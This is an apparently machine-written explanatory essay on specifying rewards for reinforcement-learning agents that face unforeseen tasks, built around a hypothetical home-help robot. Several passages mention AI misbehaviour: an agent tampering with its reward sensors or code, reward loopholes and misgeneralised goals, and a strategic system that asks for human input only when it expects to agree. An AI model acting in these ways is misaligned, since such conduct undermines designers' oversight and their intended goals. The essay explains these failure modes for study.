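# Specifying rewards for agents that must learn across a lifetime of unknown tasks

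## What a reward, a task and a lifetime of learning are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a computer program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error to behave in whatever way earns it the most reward. Its designers have to decide what earns reward. This is easy for a program that plays Go, because they can decide before training starts to reward only winning. It is much harder for a machine that will work among people for years and meet tasks its designers didn't foresee. They could look for one reward general enough to serve in all those tasks, leave the reward open until a user states a task, or build in a reward for learning itself and let the machine practise before anyone gives it a task. Researchers have tried all three, some in mainstream machine learning and some in developmental robotics, a smaller field that uses human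 infant development as its model.

A company might sell a home-help robot, with cameras, two arms and a pair of hands, to households its engineers have never visited. The robot should clear tables, fold laundry and do whatever else the household turns out to need. Real products fall some way short of this. 1X sells a domestic humanoid, NEO, for $20,000, but a human operator in a virtual-reality headset steers it, according to a Russian press report, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had finished 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) lists the chores as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, so the homes were new but the company had picked the work. Even a single chore can be difficult.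 Floor-cleaning robots have sold by the million and engineers have tuned them for years, but *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020) points out that a significant number of buyers give them up because the robot's behaviour does not suit their home.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of the robot's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five parts, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels S, A, P, R and γ. S is the set of states, where a state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests the positions of the dirt and of the objects in the way. The home-help robot's state would have to include the dishes, the cat and whether the dishwasher is running. A is the set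 of actions. The transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The standard version also assumes that P and R stay the same over time, which is a strong assumption for a household where a baby is learning to crawl.

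What the robot learns is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Following a policy produces a string of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the goal of learning, in the formulation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the task is to get a mug from the table into the dishwasher. The reward function gives +10 for the move that puts the mug in, −20 for a move that breaks it and −1 for any other move. The attempt ends once the mug is either in or broken. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A careful policy takes four moves and never breaks the mug, so its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A hasty policy takes two moves, and on a tiled floor the second breaks the mug one time in five. That second move is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so the expected return is −1 + 0.9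 × 4 = 2.6, which is lower than the careful policy's. In a kitchen with a cork floor, the mug breaks only one time in ten, and the hasty policy's expected return rises to −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, which is higher than the careful policy's. The best behaviour differs between the two kitchens because their transitions differ, even though the reward function is the same.

The robot does not know these odds at first and has to learn them by acting. Many algorithms maintain a value function, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* as an estimate, for each state, of the reward still to come after it. The algorithm corrects the estimate as rewards arrive and favours actions that lead to states of higher value. The total reward over the agent's lifetime is what matters, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for only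 about half a percent as much as an immediate one. A designer who cares about years of service has to set γ very close to 1 or measure the average reward per step instead.

### Whose reward it is

The reward function is a rule, whereas the observed reward is the number that reaches the robot at a given moment, which can differ from what the rule gives. Suppose the robot uses a camera inside the dishwasher to detect whether the mug is in. If steam fogs the lens, the robot can put the mug in and receive −1, even though the rule gives +10 for the true state of the kitchen. For this sort of reason, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward from the one the designers intended. The observed reward depends on sensors and a computer program, either of which can fail, and a capable agent might find ways to interfere with them.

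Food lies outside an animal, but neurons inside the animal produce the reward signal, so Singh and colleagues consider textbook diagrams that show reward arriving from the environment seriously misleading as a picture of animals. The home-help robot's reward also comes from inside it, from hardware and code that its designers could have chosen differently.

The designer's objective, which is what the people who build an agent want from its behaviour, can differ from the internal reward, which is the reward function they build into it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use separate symbols for the objective (R_E) and the internal reward (R_I), and observe that most research sets them equal without asking whether it should. One of their experiments uses a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one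 corridor, and the bird cannot see it until both are on the same square. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. When the internal reward was also for eating worms, the bird ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, while a bird that moved at random ate 0.006. When the internal reward was mostly for actions the bird had not recently tried in the same place, it ate 0.0745. The difference comes from the bird's limits, above all that it had no record of which corridors it had already searched. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward.

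The designer's objective is a formula in the bird's world, but the company selling the home-help robot wants, roughly, households that are glad they bought it, and nobody can compute that. Reinforcement learning nonetheless rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, credit the hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable number exists and doesn't help designers find it.

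### Tasks, and examples in place of rewards

A task is something the agent may have to achieve in a particular environment, and either a reward function or a goal can define it. Goals allow one reward function to cover many tasks. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward function with two inputs, the history so far and the current goal, so the same function can reward putting a mug in the dishwasher or on the shelf, depending on the goal. A robot's task distribution is the probability of each task coming up in its life. Identical robots in two households can have very different task distributions.

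The other common way to specify behaviour is a curated example set, a collection of demonstrations, labelled cases or rated outputs that someone chooses in advance for the agent to learn from. In the simplest case, a person folds towels while the robot's cameras record, and the learning program adjusts itself until it produces much the same movement as the person did in each recorded situation. The choice of examples takes the place of a reward function for folding, because the robot is trained to treat whatever the demonstrators did as correct. In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) contrasts these methods, which depend on data from a tutor, with trial and error, in which the agent gathers its own data. Salvador reports that in Figure's trials the completion rate was 9% without the company's dataset of human behaviour and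 56% with it.

### Four kinds of learning over many tasks

Researchers loosely use four terms to describe learning when an agent has more than one thing to learn. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the phrase "open-ended learning" in 2022, and found hardly any that tried to define it.

Multi-task learning means that one agent learns a set of tasks, which in the simplest case is fixed. The company trains its robot in a warehouse on thirty chores, then freezes the program and ships it. The chores come in random order and aren't arranged to build on each other. The robot learns nothing more in the home, so the set stays at thirty.

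Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Go is not continual, since an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning. Vacuuming a flat is continual if the tenants keep rearranging the furniture in ways the robot has not met before. The robot has only one chore and gains no new kind of skill, but it would get worse if it stopped adjusting.

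Abel and colleagues ran a small experiment of this sort. Their agent moved through ten Markov decision processes on the same grid, each with its own walls and rewards, and at every step there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the active process would change without notice. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. One kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other let the rate shrink to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward. Sigaud and colleagues object to the general idea on the grounds that if the same few configurations keep coming back, an agent could learn the answer to each and then stop, so the need to keep learning reflects forgetting and not novelty. The objection is partly right, because under the definition, whether a problem is continual depends on a chosen set of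 fixed behaviours among which the agent searches, and a different set can make the same problem not continual. The defence is that real agents' limited memory and computing power largely determine which set the designer can use.

Some writers treat "lifelong" as another word for "continual", as Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) do in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Others use it more narrowly to mean the ability to keep old skills while gaining new ones, as when a robot learns to iron and can still fold towels.

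Curriculum learning concerns the order in which an agent trains on tasks. To teach the robot to take a bath towel from a full laundry basket and fold it, a trainer starts with a flat hand towel, moves on to a crumpled one, and introduces the basket last. The final task is the only goal, and training ends when the robot can do it.

Open-ended learning keeps adding new skills and goals without a fixed list. Sigaud and colleagues define it through a process that produces things over time, such as goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at any moment, it will later produce something new to that observer, so the number of distinct goals has no upper limit. A robot told to move a little faster each day, always approaching its top speed without reaching it, satisfies this definition for anyone who accepts each new speed as a new goal. Sigaud and colleagues want stricter observers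 for that reason. A better example is a household that asks the robot to descale a kettle, then to assemble a cot, then to thread a sewing machine, with no end to the requests and no planned curriculum. The learning would be open-ended even if the robot forgot how to descale the kettle. It would also be continual in Abel's sense, because an agent that has to meet new goals forever can never stop learning. Continual learning need not be open-ended, however, as the vacuuming robot shows.

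Definitions differ on how much the designers know in advance. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses the term "open-ended reinforcement learning" when the designers know the set of possible environments but not their probabilities, if they have any. Doncieux and colleagues go further and require that the system be able to learn when its designer knew neither the task nor the surroundings. The home-help robot faces this harder case if its makers cannot foresee what households will ask it to do.

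### Developmental robotics

Developmental robotics began from that position. Alan Turing is usually cited as its forerunner, because he proposed in 1950 that instead of programming an adult mind one might program a child's and then educate it. Systematic work began only at the end of the century. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, trace the field to a rejection of the view that the mind is a computer manipulating symbols, in favour of the view that thinking grows out of a body acting in the world. They say that engineers wanted more autonomous and adaptable robots, while psychologists and neuroscientists wanted a physical test bed for their theories of development. Infants gave engineers a working example of skills that build on one another, since a baby cannot master reaching until it can control its gaze and head and hold its trunk steady.

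In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (*Science*, January 2001), Weng, McClelland and colleagues proposed a developmental approach to building robots. They argued that a traditional engineer starts with a task, designs a representation to fit it and writes a program that can never go beyond that representation. A developmental engineer instead designs a body and a general learning program, switches the robot on and leaves people to "raise" it. The program cannot be specific to a task because the programmer does not know what the robot's future owners will teach it.

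Their early prototype, a robot called SAIL, learned to navigate after people had pushed it along the corridors of a large building. A minder let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button depending on what it did. The buttons remove the need to define in advance what deserves reward, but a person must be present to press them.

Much of the later work tried to reduce that drawback with intrinsic motivation, a built-in reward for learning or exploring, regardless of which tasks come later. In *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020) still described the aim much as Weng's group had, as agents that can face situations unknown at design time. Of the open problems they listed, they singled out how an agent can set its own goals so that the skills it learns are later useful for tasks nobody had in mind at the time.

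## Whether designers can anticipate the tasks

Developmental roboticists usually start by arguing that nothing designers specify in advance will be enough for a general-purpose robot. They reason that the robot will meet tasks its designers never listed, and that anything the designers specify, whether a reward function or a curated example set, covers only the cases they considered.

Unlike a list, a rule can cover cases its author never thought of. The rules of addition, for example, give an answer for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever added. Similarly, the rule "reward the robot when it does what the user asked" applies to descaling a kettle even if the designers never thought of kettles. A fixed specification might therefore work on tasks its designers didn't anticipate, but they would have tested it only on other tasks, so they would have no assurance that it gives the right answer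 on these.

### Tasks unknown at programming time

Weng and colleagues include designers' ignorance of the tasks in their definition of a developmental robot. Their table of properties that distinguish developmental programs from traditional ones lists it alongside the ability to generate a representation of an unknown task and to learn while acting, as animals do.

Weng and colleagues' reasons were partly practical. The light that reaches one pixel of a camera depends on the lighting, the object's shape and surface, the viewing angle and the camera itself. An engineer who programs a robot for a particular visual task has to study all of these, which becomes intractable for something as broad as vision or speech. A general learning program only has to pick up the main statistical patterns in what the camera receives, so they expected it to be simpler than the world it learned about. They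 were also encouraged by experiments in which neuroscientists connected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory pathway early in life. The auditory cortex came to represent what the visual cortex normally does, and the animals learned visual tasks with it. This is good evidence that one learning mechanism can serve two senses, but weaker evidence that a mechanism can do without any foreknowledge of tasks, because ferrets' brains had evolved over a very long time to handle the tasks ferrets face.

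Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, put the contrast into symbols. They treat the human developer as a function H that produces an agent A. A traditional developer starts from the ecological conditions E_c, meaning the surroundings in which the robot will operate, and from a task T:

A = H(E_c, T)

A developmental programmer has only the conditions, and produces a "newborn" agent at time zero:

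A(0) = H(E_c)

For the home-help robot, E_c would include stairs, wet floors, door handles at adult height and small children. The programmer may guess at likely tasks, but in Weng and Zhang's view nobody can write a task-specific representation without an actual task.

In the second formula, the designers still choose all of A(0), a complete machine with a body, sensors and a learning program, before they know any of the tasks. If nothing fixed at design time could be enough, a developmental robot would fail too. So the argument can only apply to what designers specify about tasks, and they still have to specify how the robot learns.

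In robotics, *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) still treats it as typical that nobody knows the full range of future tasks before deployment. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, extends the point to everything else that engineers usually settle in advance. For example, a robot that tells objects apart by shape and weight may find that colour works better in a particular home. A robot that finds the quick-wash setting on a washing machine by repeatedly looking and pressing may later discover a short fixed sequence of presses that selects it.

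### Building the states and actions too

Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Open-Ended Learning*, worked out what such a robot would have to do. They number the tasks k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and make three assumptions:

1. No single set of states and actions can efficiently represent all the decisions that the tasks require, so the robot needs a separate Markov decision process for each task.
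2. The robot has to build these processes on the fly, as it meets the tasks.
3. The robot already has a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can solve a task once its Markov decision process is complete.

The usual difficulty in reinforcement learning is finding a good policy. The third assumption sets that aside and leaves the difficulty of setting up the problem.

The robot begins with S₀, its raw sensor readings, and A₀, its motor commands. During task k it receives an observed reward r_k(t) at each time t, and from these rewards it must infer the reward function R_k, which specifies which states earn the reward. Suppose a user gives the home-help robot a reward of 1 whenever it brings back a kettle without limescale, and 0 otherwise. If the robot's states record only where the kettle is and whether it is full, then "empty kettle, on the counter" earns 1 on some days and 0 on others.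 If half the kettles were clean, the robot's best estimate would be R = 0.5, from which it can't learn what to do differently. Once its states also record whether there is a white crust inside, it can learn from the same rewards that a kettle earns 1 without the crust and 0 with it. Improving the reward could not have helped, because the robot's original states could not represent limescale.

Doncieux and colleagues define an open-ended learning process as one that starts with an initial state space S₀, an initial action space A₀ and a learning algorithm, and builds the Markov decision processes that the agent's tasks require. The states it produces must explain when rewards occur, and the actions must let the agent control those states. The agent's path through the states should be as predictable as possible, and the learning algorithm should be able to reach a policy that maximises the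 reward.

An action can be defined by a policy, a test of success and a time limit. "Take the lid off the kettle" might consist of a rule for moving the fingers, a check that the lid is off and a limit of twenty seconds, after which the attempt counts as a failure. Once a robot can do this reliably, it can treat the action as a single step in filling the kettle, so new actions build on old ones.

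The paper ends with eight challenges. In their later paper on the DREAM architecture, Doncieux and colleagues sorted them into two groups. The first four in the table arise with a single task, and the other four arise only with several tasks.

| Challenge | An example from the home-help robot |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the observed reward | Working out that the reward was for the missing limescale and had nothing to do with the counter |
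| Acquiring skills | Finding movements that reliably turn a crusted kettle into a clean one |
| Learning states, actions and policy together | Having to learn what crust is, how to scrub and when to scrub, when each depends on the others |
| Coping with sparse rewards | Moving at random for hours without ever descaling anything, and so never receiving a reward |
| Detecting a change of task | Noticing that the user has begun to reward tidying, though nobody announced it |
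| Ordering what to learn | Choosing between more practice on kettles and a start on assembling the cot |
| Finding relevant knowledge | Recognising, among hundreds of skills, that opening jars bears on opening kettles |
| Transferring knowledge | Learning to descale a coffee machine faster because of the kettle |

The most doubtful of the three assumptions is that no single set of states and actions will do. It is a claim about efficiency, and Doncieux and colleagues themselves name the alternative, one generic representation for every task. In the DREAM paper they accepted that neural networks can go straight from camera images to motor commands, but objected that such networks need a lot of meaningful data, which an arm moving at random won't supply because it rarely touches an object. Engineers have since found other sources of data. Su cites RT-2, a model that draws on images and text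 from the web and expresses a robot's movements in the same format as words, which helps robots respond to new objects and instructions. Sigaud and colleagues observe that every other framework they know for learning many tasks uses one format of states and actions throughout, and they doubt that open-ended learning requires building new representations. In the kettle example, the robot only has to be able to learn to tell crust from no crust, which a large enough network might do within a single representation.

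### Three degrees of ignorance

How far the argument holds depends on how little the designers know. At best, they know the task distribution. Suppose the company has records from thousands of similar households and knows every chore that comes up and how often. It writes rewards for the commonest chores, which make up 99% of requests, and leaves out the rest. If a household makes ten requests a day, the chance that at least one of them falls outside the list in the first thirty days is

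1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The robot will almost certainly meet a task that nobody listed. The designers still have little to worry about, because they know that about one request in a hundred will be for an unlisted task and can decide whether more coverage is worth the money. If a rare chore matters a great deal, such as turning off the gas, they can add it. They anticipated every task, including those they left off the list. Methods that choose one reward function for many environments generally assume this kind of knowledge.

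A more realistic company could describe any chore that somebody named, but doesn't know which chores will come up or how often. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) separate uncertainties, which evidence from experience can address, from unknowns, which it can't. They distrust even simulated scenarios, because nobody knows how probable the scenarios are. That seems too strict for chores, because the company can gather evidence from trial homes. If the trial homes make 10,000 requests, and 300 are for chores that come up only once, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next request is for a new chore at 300 / 10,000, or 3%. The company learns roughly how often requests will be for chores missing from its list, but not which chores those are, and the estimate applies only to households like those in the trial.

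A fixed list of rewards is a poor choice for this company, but it can use a reward function that takes the current goal as an input and let the user supply that goal. General models that accept new tasks in words work in roughly this way. The designers can therefore fix the form of the reward years before the household chooses a task.

The hardest tasks need concepts that the designers lack. A family might ask the robot to set the table "the way we do it for Nana", or to clean a kind of appliance invented five years after the robot shipped. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish first-order problems, in which all goals come from one goal space (a set of possible goals), from second-order problems, in which new goal spaces also keep appearing. If every goal is an arrangement of objects, the robot can receive new goals indefinitely, but it can't receive the goal "no milk in the fridge has gone off".

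Here the designers cannot write the specification, and leaving the goal blank to be filled in later may not help if the robot has no way to represent the goal. Many requests that seem to be of this kind are easier, though. The family can explain that Nana likes small glasses, no candles and the chair with arms, using words the engineers already knew. Checking the milk is harder. A robot with no sense of smell may be unable to do it however well anyone explains, and that limit comes from the body the designers chose in advance.

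### Unknown to whom

Whether a task is unknown depends on the observer. Sigaud and colleagues similarly define open-endedness by what an observer finds new. The observer can be a person or an algorithm, and two observers can disagree. For example, an engineer who thinks of all housework as moving objects from one place to another may see nothing new in ten years of requests, even though the robot and the family see something new every week.

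The remedy depends on who lacks the knowledge. Descaling a kettle is new to the robot but familiar to its engineers, who can prepare the robot for it before it ships. Only the family knows about Nana's table, so the robot will have to learn about it from them. Nobody can prepare the robot for an appliance that does not exist yet. The argument about designers concerns only what the designers don't know, and much of what is new to a robot can be something they anticipated.

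The definition also requires endless novelty, but a real robot eventually wears out, as Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss finite lifespans. A robot that gets ten requests a day for ten years receives about 36,500. A complete list of its tasks would be finite and not very long, but nobody could write it until the ten years were over.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying a similar problem in contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every possible state of the world, so that the worker's interests exactly matched the employer's. People can hardly ever write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what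 happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go through the reasons contracts have gaps and find a parallel in reward design for most of them. The drafters may fail to think of a circumstance. They may suspect it exists but decide that working it out would take too much effort. They may also leave something out because no court could verify it, just as engineers leave out a reward they have no technique for implementing. The last two reasons would apply even to a company that knew its task distribution perfectly. It might know that every family wants a clean table and still be unable to compute whether a particular table is clean enough for a particular family. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right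 reward for each.

Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to sign an incomplete contract and renegotiate than to settle every detail on poor information. By the same reasoning, a company might do well to leave part of a household robot's reward unspecified until the robot is in the home.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward depends only on the boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also didn't mention the vase would walk round it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. A mover who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A blanket penalty for disturbing things would not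 reproduce those terms, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

The comparison is good evidence that any written specification will have gaps, but much weaker evidence that such a specification must fail, since most of the economy runs on incomplete contracts. These contracts work because people fill the gaps from outside the document, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will need to do something similar. On this view, how well a robot handles an unlisted task depends partly on how much it can draw on human custom when its reward gives no guidance.

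### Worlds larger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a different reason to doubt fixed specifications. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the claim that, in many decision problems, the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In a talk summarised by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), Javed concluded that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Bigger computers would not necessarily help, because the world grows more complex as computing power becomes available. A home-help robot with twice the memory, for example, may have to deal with twice as many smart appliances.

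*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version, in which the agent is a program that runs inside its own world. One of its examples of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so it could in principle contain a learning agent, and an agent of any size would occupy only a finite patch of it. In this setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

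That result depends on how success is measured. Lewandowski and colleagues score the agent on "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience. An agent must keep adapting to score well on this measure, so it is unsurprising that its score falls when it stops. A family that wants clean dishes would judge the agent by a different objective.

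A large world can also have a reward that is easy to specify. Go has far more positions than any computer could store, and its reward function takes one line. The big world hypothesis is a reason to expect that a robot will have to keep learning even if its designers know every task, but it doesn't imply that they can't state the tasks. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) makes the further claim that designers in a large and complex world cannot anticipate how an agent's design may need to change. This is reasonable, since designers are small compared with the world too.

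*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* cites as a counterpoint the platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that large models trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. If they are right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator might carry its skills into the real world without further training. It would then know how kettles, fabrics and hinges behave in homes it had never seen, though it would still have to find out what each family wanted.

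### Kinds of task, narrow robots and asking

A sceptic can reply that designers need to foresee only kinds of task, not individual ones. A designer who has provided for "put this object in that place" has provided for mugs, jugs and objects not yet on sale. *OpenRUA* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Its agent, which writes and revises its own control programs, succeeded on 26.3% of multi-step tasks whose types were in a benchmark's training set and 28.1% of those whose types were held out. The agent had learned no motor skills from demonstrations, so it had little to gain from a task's type being in the training set. Both rates are low, and the benchmark's makers had thought of all the tasks, so the result applies to chores that designers can describe, not to those that need new concepts. The developmental approach also depends on foreseeing things in general terms, since E_c describes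 the kind of world the robot will live in. The reply is largely right about movements and objects. It is less convincing about standards, because tidying is one kind of task but families differ in what they mean by "tidy".

Another reply is that few robots need to be so general. Van Lier and colleagues concede that engineers mostly build robots for a specific purpose, and that fully open-ended learning is far from what industry needs. The designers of a floor-cleaning robot know its one task, and the difficulty for them is that it must work in unfamiliar homes. But a specific purpose limits only the settings in which a robot works. Van Lier and colleagues point out that if the robot learns on the job, its designers still cannot fully anticipate what it will learn. They expect this difficulty to be greater for general-purpose machines, which include the home-help robot.

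Sigaud and colleagues object that every task in Doncieux's framework comes with a reward from outside, although designers who cannot anticipate a task cannot supply its reward in advance. The most practical reply is that a household robot can ask the people it lives with, who can supply the reward when the task arises. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent teachable if other people can influence the goals it generates, by showing it something, instructing it or giving it feedback. The designers of a teachable robot don't need to have anticipated every task.

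Asking also has limits, because the robot must first notice that there is something to ask about. The box-carrying robot has no reason to ask about a vase that doesn't affect its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a willingness to seek human input could be a sign that a powerful system shares its designers' aims, but add that a strategic system could ask only when it expected to agree with the answer. The answer may also be less informative than it seems. "Well done" is an observed reward, and the robot must still work out which of its actions earned it.

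Even a perfectly clear answer gives the robot a goal but not the ability to reach it. If a family wants a cot assembled by tonight and the robot has never held a screwdriver, it may need weeks of practice, which it could have done earlier while the house was empty. No task was set then, so no task reward could have prompted it to practise. Doncieux and colleagues expect this to be common over a lifetime of learning, so they make intrinsic motivation a critical part of their framework.

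## How a reward function fails on tasks it was not written for

The company could ship its robot with a reward function that its engineers wrote for tidying living rooms, with a few test homes in mind. The robot gets +1 for each object it moves from the floor into a storage box and a small penalty for each second it takes. This reward can fail in four ways in a new home, and each failure needs a different fix.

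The reward may not account for something new. One family has just varnished its hallway, and the reward has no term for wet varnish, so the robot gets the same reward for crossing it as for crossing carpet. The reward may also encourage the wrong behavior. Another family has left a 500-piece jigsaw half finished on the floor, and the robot earns a point for every piece it boxes up. Or the reward may be too sparse to learn from. If the engineers give only a single +1 for a completely tidy room, a robot that starts out moving at random will hardly ever earn it. Lastly, the reward may be right, but the robot may have learned a different goal that earned just as much in training. If the box stood by the window in every test home, the robot may have learned to carry things to the window. In a home with the box by the door, it would then pile toys under the window and earn nothing.

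An engineer can tell these failures apart by comparing the reward the robot earns with what the family wants. With the varnish and the jigsaw, the robot earns a high reward but the family is unhappy, so the reward function needs changing. DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes the exploitation of loopholes in general to faults in how people specified the task, not in the learning algorithm. With the toys under the window, the robot is competent but earns no reward, and a better reward function would not have helped.

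When a neural network computes the reward from camera images, it is hard to tell whether the reward function doesn't cover a task or scores it wrongly, because the network outputs a number for any image, even one showing something absent from its training data.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never thinks to penalise lava. A heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour on her lava-free training ground, so the robot can't infer from its absence whether she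 minds lava.

The method turns this into a calculation. Each possible reward is a list of weights on features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. Let v be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the weights she really meant, and f(v) the average feature counts that a robot following v would collect on the training ground. The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there, by her own true standard:

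P(v | w) = exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The number β is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w, given v. The training ground has no lava, so whatever Alice writes, the lava weight is multiplied by a lava count of zero and drops out of the formula. The robot ends up exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn about grass, because different weights on grass would have led to different routes.

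The robot must then choose a route. Suppose the short way to the laundry room takes 4 steps and crosses 2 squares of varnish, while a detour takes 8 steps. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The engineers never thought of varnish, so the robot gives equal probability to penalties of 0 and 10 per square of varnish.

| How the robot uses the reward | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
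| Takes it literally | −4 | −8 | Short route |
| Averages over the uncertainty | −4 − 2 × 5 = −14 | −8 | Detour |
| Assumes the worst | −4 − 2 × 10 = −24 | −8 | Detour |

Planning for the average reward and planning for the worst case can favor different routes. If the robot thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that varnish has a reward of −10, the short route averages −6 and is better than the detour, but its worst case is still −24. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because, they argue, averaging is the same as planning with a single mean reward, which ignores the uncertainty. They acknowledge the drawback that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

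"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to those numbers, the robot using inverse reward design went onto lava much less often than one that optimized the reward as written. The method did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, which removed much of the evidence that the square was unusual.

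The method could fail on the jigsaw in the same way. If the robot's features do not distinguish puzzle pieces from litter, nothing about the pieces looks new and the robot has no reason to be careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method's candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward. They expected the next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) set out to do this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) added new features in successive batches of environments, and compared planning for the worst of 100 sampled rewards with subtracting a penalty for variance. A household robot would need to ask questions, because almost everything in a new home is slightly unfamiliar and a robot that avoided all of it would be useless.

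### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers usually respond to a sparse reward by adding smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call shaping. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's team of agents for the video game Dota 2 trained about ten times slower when the only reward was for winning or losing. But an added reward can teach the wrong behavior. Sony's engineers rewarded a racing agent for progress round the track, and it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough rather than risk a collision. They had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

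*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. It then tests the practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

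Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten agents for each, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. So a reward function that an engineer has tuned until it works may work only with that engineer's settings.

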